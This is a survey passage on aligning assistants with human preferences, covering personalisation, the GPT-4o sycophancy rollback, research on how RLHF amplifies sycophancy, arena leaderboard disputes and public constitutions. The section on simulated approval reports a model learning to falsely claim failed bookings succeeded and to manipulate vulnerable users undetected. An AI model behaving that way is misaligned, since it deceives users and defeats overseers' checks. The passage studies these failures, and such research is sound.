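The rule's result also depends on where each group's scale starts, which is the weakness Shirali and colleagues identified. If the minority's scores were all 10 points higher, the rule would always give B. The developer therefore has to choose a starting point, for instance by deciding which response counts as barely acceptable to each group. In practice, balancing competing goals also makes training unstable, and training several reward models is expensive (*MPO*, 2025).

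### Learning one person's taste

Personalisation avoids a compromise by giving different people different responses. A common method describes responses using the same set of features for all users, and learns how much each user cares about each feature. User $u$'s score for response $y$ is $w_u\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ lists the features and $w_u$ lists that user's weights. For each user, the system only has to learn the weights, which takes far less data than learning a whole reward model.

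UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), does this without retraining the language model. The model writes a fixed pool of candidates, the user compares a few pairs, and each choice rules out some of the weights the user might give to different qualities. Suppose the pool for the deposit question has four candidates that differ in directness and warmth. The user picks A over B, so directness matters more to them than warmth. They then pick C over A, so directness matters less than 1.5 times as much as warmth. The last column gives each candidate's value if a point of warmth is worth 1.

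| Candidate | Directness | Warmth | Value to this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 to 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 to 3.75 |

Two choices are enough to pick D, which the user never saw.

In tests with people, the researchers evaluated UserAlign after 5 and 10 choices on questions about food, with 20 candidates per question, and after 10 and 20 choices on images, with 40 candidates. A simple knockout tournament would need 19 choices to find a favourite among 20 candidates and 39 among 40. The researchers ran 120 sessions for each setting, though in one condition participants played a character from a short description instead of expressing their own tastes.

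UserAlign needs so few choices partly because it assumes that users never contradict themselves. If the user in the example had picked A over B by mistake, and really cared twice as much about warmth, the best candidate would have been C. Repeated judgements of chatbot responses suggested that people pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. At that rate, only about 11% of ten-choice sessions would contain no mistakes.

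The task is also narrower than learning someone's general taste. A few choices may identify the best of 20 recipes for a user but reveal little about how that user would want legal advice presented. Chen and colleagues found that a typical PRISM participant's six or so conversations were too few to show even that person's preference for response length.

### Tests with real people

Many tests of personalisation rely on simulated users or stand-ins for preferences. *PersRM-R1* (2025), for example, describes a reward model that can work from a single sample of someone's writing. It reached about 94% accuracy on two collections of texts, compared with 68% to 69% for a general reward model. But people don't necessarily want to read text in the style they write. The main test in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes one question per user and withholds the user's profile, so it measures how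 well a reward model predicts a stranger's preference.

PRISM-X remains the strongest test, because its participants judged a model trained on their own earlier ratings. They chose it only 3.3 percentage points more often than the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, looked for the stage at which personalisation fails. Using 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users, they had human annotators check three steps: inferring facts about the user, choosing which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing a response that uses them.

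At the first step, annotators doubted or rejected far more of the inferences from real conversations than of those from the synthetic conversations that researchers often use. More than half of the doubtful inferences were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In other cases, the model mistook details in a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. At the second step, models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did.

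Even when relevant facts were available, annotators judged the personalised response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. AI judges gave personalised responses much higher scores than people did, and reward models trained on the human ratings predicted them only modestly well. A developer who relied on an AI judge would therefore overestimate how well personalisation works.

The annotators were not the users whose conversations they read, so they had to guess what those users would appreciate. The users might have been more pleased, or more disturbed by how much the model had inferred. The first step can also be fixed. In a trial with 250 inferences, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% when a small classifier trained on human judgements flagged weak inferences for revision.

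### How far to personalise

The best argument for personalisation is that many disagreements don't need a collective answer. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that it may be a mistake to assume preferences must be combined at all. In the two-group example, giving each group its favourite response yields an average utility of 0.60, while the best single response, A, yields 0.52. But the system has to know which group each user belongs to. If it identifies members of both groups correctly with probability $q$, the average utility is $0.34+0.26q$, so personalisation beats always giving A only when $q$ is above about 69%. The evidence from PRISM-X and the 50 chatbot users suggests that systems may often fall short of that.

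Length and format caused many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Developers can let users choose these settings instead of guessing what they prefer, since a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to reverse. Other disagreements should not be left to the user alone. For example, a personal reward model would learn a user's desire for help harassing a former partner as readily as a preference for short answers.

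Personalisation also requires records that link choices to people, and those records can reveal their health, politics or religion. A system that learns someone's political views may select the facts and arguments they already like, and their approval then reinforces that selection. None of the experiments here followed people for long enough to show whether such echo chambers form.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues described the trade-offs of personalised alignment in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They argued that it could make models more useful and less dominated by one culture, but warned of mass profiling, loss of privacy, reinforced biases and the exploitation of vulnerable people. In an earlier paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), they proposed three tiers of limits. The law sets the outer limit, the company providing the model can add its own restrictions,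 and users adjust the model's behaviour within both.

These tiers work better for harmful requests than for echo chambers, because telling people what they want to hear is usually legal and may be profitable. A company could add a narrower rule that personalisation may change how an answer is presented but not which facts it contains. One tenant could then get four steps and another could get a sympathetic paragraph, but both answers would give the same deadline for disputing the deduction.

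## Records from deployed products: learning from users' reactions

When a company adapts an assistant to its users, their reactions to the product are the cheapest evidence of what they like. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rephrase a request that failed, ask for a new answer or vote between two models. They do this for free, and unlike most paid annotators, they are judging answers to questions they wanted to ask. But people often reward an answer for pleasing them, so a model trained on their reactions may learn to please them.

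### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

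The update combined several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning.

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, but no release test measured sycophancy |
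| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off and worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease because users had reacted well in the A/B test, and later called this "the wrong call". The test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would tend to pass.

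By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try new versions early and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but it did not explain how it would measure this.

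### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI is a good source on what it changed, what its tests showed and why it went ahead, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so they do not establish that the signal was responsible.

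The accounts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, while the second describes the reward signal based on it as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in training in some other way.

It is at least plausible that individually harmless changes combined badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer earns 0.5 more total reward than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.2. If the starting model writes both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, about 5% of answers are flattering after any one change and 73% after all three.

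### Why agreement wins comparisons

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human feedback well before this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a text more praise if the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

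To see whether human choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then used the features to predict which response the annotator had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

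The way a correction is written also affects whether it is rated above agreement. Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive responses that agreed with the user to truthful ones. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and each agreeing response was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary agreeing responses would probably be preferred less often.

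### How training amplifies a small preference

A preference of six percentage points sounds too weak to produce the GPT-4o update, but training can enlarge it, as it did the 73% majority in the deposit example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to sycophancy. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with a user's false belief. Their result for the share after RLHF can be written as

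$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the same average over responses that don't. Sycophancy grows whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose the two kinds of response are equally good in other ways and people choose the agreeing one 56% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap is only 0.24. If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 10% of the time, training raises this to 12% at $\beta = 1$, but to 55% at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs before training is much safer, since a starting rate of 0.1% rises only to about 1.1% at $\beta = 0.1$.

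The same pressure can reduce sycophancy when the reward model favours corrections. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers also had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the rest. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and others did not.

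Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, as product users do. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent annotator may not.

### How much people prefer agreement

A general preference for agreeable answers could be harmless, since agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

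| User's claim | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The Meta team concludes that the preference is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that annotators simply like flattery. But a model rewarded during training for agreeing with correct users may still learn to agree with everyone.

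Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, is the closest of the three to a deployed product. Its voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the large gap on invalid moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also acted as the user and showed a much smaller gap. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the conjecture is right.

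Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for AI feedback and explicit rules, which need not inherit annotators' biases. But AI judges can be biased too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judging rubrics, and it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they suppressed them. The team had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

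They also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn worse ways to earn approval than flattery. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users who were seeking personal advice, discussing politics or booking a trip. The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these situations, but within a few rounds it was learning to win approval at the users' expense. When a booking failed, for example, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error.

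In another version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful responses. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and treated them differently. A company watching average approval would have trouble noticing, because if approval in this group rose from 50% to 100%, the overall figure would rise by one percentage point and look like a small improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, and using another model to filter out bad conversations worked only partly. Both methods sometimes led the model to subtler forms of manipulation.

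The simulation made the behaviour easy to learn, because the researchers wrote the rule by which vulnerable users gave approval, and the users' descriptions hinted at their vulnerability. The experiment shows that the behaviour can arise without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers argue that a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers is enough to produce it.

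### What users say in conversation

A thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong, but users often explain the problem in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They looked for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

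Praise was a poor guide to which answers a developer should reward. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Rewarding every praised answer would reinforce some of the behaviour the developer most wants to prevent.

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the results. For a Vicuna model trained on WildChat, using the complaints increased the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. It lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's score of 26.0 before training. One possible reason is that a model taught to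 guess what users left unsaid follows clear instructions less closely.

Finding the feedback automatically was also difficult. In the hand-labelled conversations, a GPT-4o-mini classifier found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Mislabelled training data may therefore explain some of the disappointing results.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, put much of the blame on the tests. They planted errors in good answers so they knew what needed fixing, then asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback. They also used complaints from 1,000 real conversations.

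| Model and data | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

When the larger model fixed a real complaint only if given feedback, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 34% of the time. The judge tended to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections. An evaluation that relies on such a judge can therefore make useful feedback appear to have no benefit.

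The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real conversations. There, another model judged whether an answer had dealt with the user's complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). Answers written with the complaint in view will also address it more often, whether or not the user was right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but did no training, so they have not shown that the benefit carries over to new questions.

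Their results do suggest which feedback is worth collecting. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the smaller model how to fix the problem raised its success rate from 49% to 81%. Telling it only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, raised the rate to 60%. The researchers also judged that only 48% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint reflects their own needs rather than a fault in the recipe.

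### Public votes between models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The operators, known over the years as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model and publish a ranking. In 2025 LMArena reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models. Visitors enter new prompts every day, so a model can't rank well just by memorising old test questions.

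Voters respond to presentation as well as content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and found that the ranking changed after adjusting for length and formatting. LMSYS later also adjusted for emotional tone and the number of emojis. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) describes similar biases towards lists, bold text and links, and warns that models can exploit them to climb the leaderboard.

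Adjusting for style does not necessarily identify the best model. Arena's operators acknowledge that their analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and a clear layout can make an answer more useful. To separate the effects of style and content, the operators would have to randomly vary the style of the same answer, which they planned to do.

Companies have a strong incentive to please these voters. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 model it had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

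### The dispute over the leaderboard

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of 27 is likely to have been raised by it.

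The audit also found that large companies received more data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the prompts and votes, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 30%. To show the value of such data, the researchers trained a model on different amounts of it. With more data, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

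Arena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't prove that human voters would like the model more. Arena promised to mark retired models and, if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

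Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both estimates come from simulations whose spread they chose. In a real test, they entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 21 points each way, overlap.

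That is true, but it is also why choosing the best score gives an advantage. If those are 95% margins, the highest of 27 scores for identical models would on average be about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, yet the two identical entries were 17 points apart and four other models scored between them.

New votes remove the effect of luck on a version's score, but not the effect of its real appeal to the site's visitors. Arena sees it as a benefit that testing helps companies find the version people like best. That is right if visitors' votes are a good measure of quality, but the evidence on style and agreement gives some reason to doubt that they are. Willison complained that Arena's first replies avoided the main issue, because the hidden scores would also have shown how well companies were doing at building useful models.

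### Approval now and benefit later

The best argument for learning from users is that they bring problems no developer would think to test. OpenAI's offline tests missed the sycophancy that became clear within two days of the full release. But even a very large number of reactions doesn't correct for bias in who chooses to respond.

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 800 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied people click thumbs-up and 5% of the others click thumbs-down, the answer gets eight thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, although most readers were satisfied. The company can still compare two versions of a model if people's clicking habits stay the same. But if one version is warmer, a larger share of its satisfied users may click thumbs-up, even if it satisfies no more people.

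Signals that don't depend on a click could reduce this bias. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read responses. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. But few users would want a chatbot to record them through a webcam, and those who agree may not be typical.

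More complete records of users' reactions would still show only what users thought at the time. Suppose the tenant with the withheld deposit gets a confident, sympathetic answer that gives the wrong deadline, and clicks thumbs-up. The tenant discovers the mistake a month later, when the claim fails, and has no reason to change the rating. Asking users again after a few weeks would catch some of these cases, and might be what OpenAI had in mind when it promised to weight long-term satisfaction. But it would miss tenants who never learn that the deadline was wrong, so the company would also need to check the advice against the law.

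## Public consultations and written principles

A company can learn from a click, a vote or a choice between two answers that someone liked an answer, but it has to guess why. Since 2023, researchers and companies have tried several ways of asking people directly what rules an assistant should follow and why. People can then explain their views, but someone else usually decides what those explanations mean for a particular answer.

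### Why choices may be the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the philosophical case against relying on choices. It criticises assumptions it calls "preferentist". On this view, people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, and a rational agent maximises expected utility. Aligning a model with one person then means satisfying that person's preferences, and with many people, satisfying their combined preferences.

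One objection is that a single score may not represent even one person's values. Suppose an annotator can't rank the two answers about the deposit because A is clearer, B is kinder, and they don't know how to weigh clarity against kindness. They pick each answer half the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score. Now add a useful phone number to A. The annotator picks the improved A over the original 95% of the time, so the model must predict that the improved A also beats B 95% of the time. But the annotator may still pick the improved A and B equally often, because the phone number doesn't help them weigh clarity against kindness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that can leave two options unranked, such as a list of separate scores or a range.

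They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which would carry over to a new situation but are missing from a record of choices. When annotators judge which of two answers is less harmful, they apply one norm, but developers often treat the result as an overall preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a model should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good tenancy adviser, for example, tells a tenant when their claim is weak, even if the tenant doesn't want to hear it. By this standard, the sycophantic GPT-4o was a bad assistant because it encouraged people to act on impulse, even though users liked its answers.

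The proposal still needs human feedback, because finding out what people expect of a good adviser means asking them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review, not a decisive argument for any one thesis.

People will also disagree about the standards. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in a 2020 article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. In his view, the process for finding them should give nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike a principle might still accept it if they consider the process fair.

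### Principles still need interpreting

One objection to written principles is that they are vague and somebody must apply them case by case. Huang and colleagues drew up a constitution with members of the public. One of its principles favours the response that is "most friendly", and another favours "clear and concise answers". For the deposit question, B is probably the friendlier response and A the clearer and more concise one. The constitution does not rank the two principles, so the choice depends on the judging model.

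OpenAI accepts much of this objection. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". The Spec therefore includes examples of hard cases and guidance for resolving some conflicts, such as that a model should be warm but should not tell white lies. OpenAI compares this to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle questions its authors did not foresee.

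According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues had found that a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles helped to steer finer points of behaviour. Anthropic now prefers to explain its reasons, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to new situations instead of "mechanically" following specific rules.

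*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that written principles are at least open to public debate. But people who agree on a principle's wording may still be surprised by how a model applies it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether members of the public could supply the principles. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

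Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure", so they did not have to take a side on every statement. The organisers started with 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues then reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and rules that this kind of training could not implement, such as reporting illegal activity.

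Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. (The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than 1,002.) Each statement $s$ then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here $P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. If everyone in the larger group agrees and 70% of the smaller group does, the score is 0.70. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74. The second statement ranks higher, although the first has more support overall (89% against 86%). The score protects a minority better than a simple majority vote would, but only if the minority votes distinctively enough for the software to identify it as a group. For example, it does not give this protection to a small religious minority spread across both groups.

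The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, or about 85% agreement in each group. The median score was 0.70, so many statements probably scored close to the cut-off. The average statement had at most about 139 votes, of which perhaps 50 came from the smaller group. With 50 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance probably decided which borderline statements were included.

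Selecting for agreement also favours general statements, such as a call for AI to be "respectful", which have the same weakness as "helpful, honest and harmless". Huang and colleagues suggest that the low polarisation they found could mean public participation can overcome partisan divides. They also acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, which is a good reason to doubt that suggestion.

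About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
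|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings are Elo scores, which the researchers calculated from annotators' choices between the models. (One label in the paper calls the last row "harmfulness", but in the text a higher score is better.) The abstract describes the two models as equivalent, but the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, though only barely. The difference is small, since a 22-point lead means annotators would prefer that model in about 53% of comparisons.

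The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. This is encouraging, but the results come from a single pair of trained models, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be. On questions from opinion polls, the public model's answers were two to three points less representative of every US political group. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial model, which would not necessarily repeat their opinions.

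None of these tests measured how closely either model followed its constitution, though the researchers give some suggestive examples. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus and the other model refused to answer.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation that started with people's judgments of specific responses. It had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria that a response might meet. They could also write their own criteria.

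Participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI had to infer which rules they would support. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec and looked for disagreements with the participants. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, although it is often taken as public approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Having the model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the agreement was due to the document.

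The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one adopted change. The Spec already allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new wording clarifies that this means content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or politician, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to specific audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which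 OpenAI deferred until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. The participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored leaflet looks harmless while a million would not. However, OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they could not respond to that argument or correct OpenAI's interpretation of their views.

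In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria from this consultation, about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The criteria show disagreements that a ranking would hide. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

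When the full set is turned into a score, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts only twice as much as an equally well-rated one from a single participant. Participants rated their own additions, which nobody else saw, so one person can draw attention to something the organisers missed, but an eccentric idea also gets considerable weight.

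To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to compare new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons. The scores matched about 75% of the crowd's combined ordering, so the criteria predict the group's average view better than they predict any one person's.

### Reaching a compromise

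Participants in these two consultations did not discuss their views with one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a way for groups to work towards a shared position. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is a language model that acts as a mediator:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question.
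2. The model drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse.
3. Members criticise the draft.
4. The model revises the statement in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and covered subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the mediation but not after just sharing their opinions, so hearing other views does not explain the result on its own. The statements also featured dissenting opinions prominently instead of only siding with the majority.

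The researchers trained the model to maximise the group's approval, using a reward model fitted to people's ratings. As with other human feedback, people may endorse a statement because it is fluent or vague enough to suit everyone. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, adds that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. The experiments concerned public policy. If a company's own model instead drafted a compromise about how that company's models should behave, participants would have good reason to ask for an independent mediator.

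*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for recording which values people consider wiser. People describe the values that should guide a model in a given context, and each value goes on a card. The cards form a "moral graph", in which each link means that people judged one card wiser than another in that context. For the distressed tenant, one card might say "give them steps to follow" and another "help them understand their rights so that they can decide". If people who wrote the first card came to see the second as wiser, the graph would record that judgment.

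A value that few people start with could therefore rank first, which is unlikely when people vote only for their initial views. But the method relies on people sharing some sense of what "wiser" means. Their judgements could also form a cycle, as majority votes can, and a link made for one context may not apply in another.

### What the current documents draw on

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies with well-known documents of this kind, use public input in different ways. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Willison counted fifteen reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Consulting experts brings in outside views, but it is very different from asking a representative sample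 to vote.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model and is written primarily for Claude. The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects to this choice of audience. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he argues that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version. The objection is persuasive because people can't easily debate principles that were written for Claude rather than for them.

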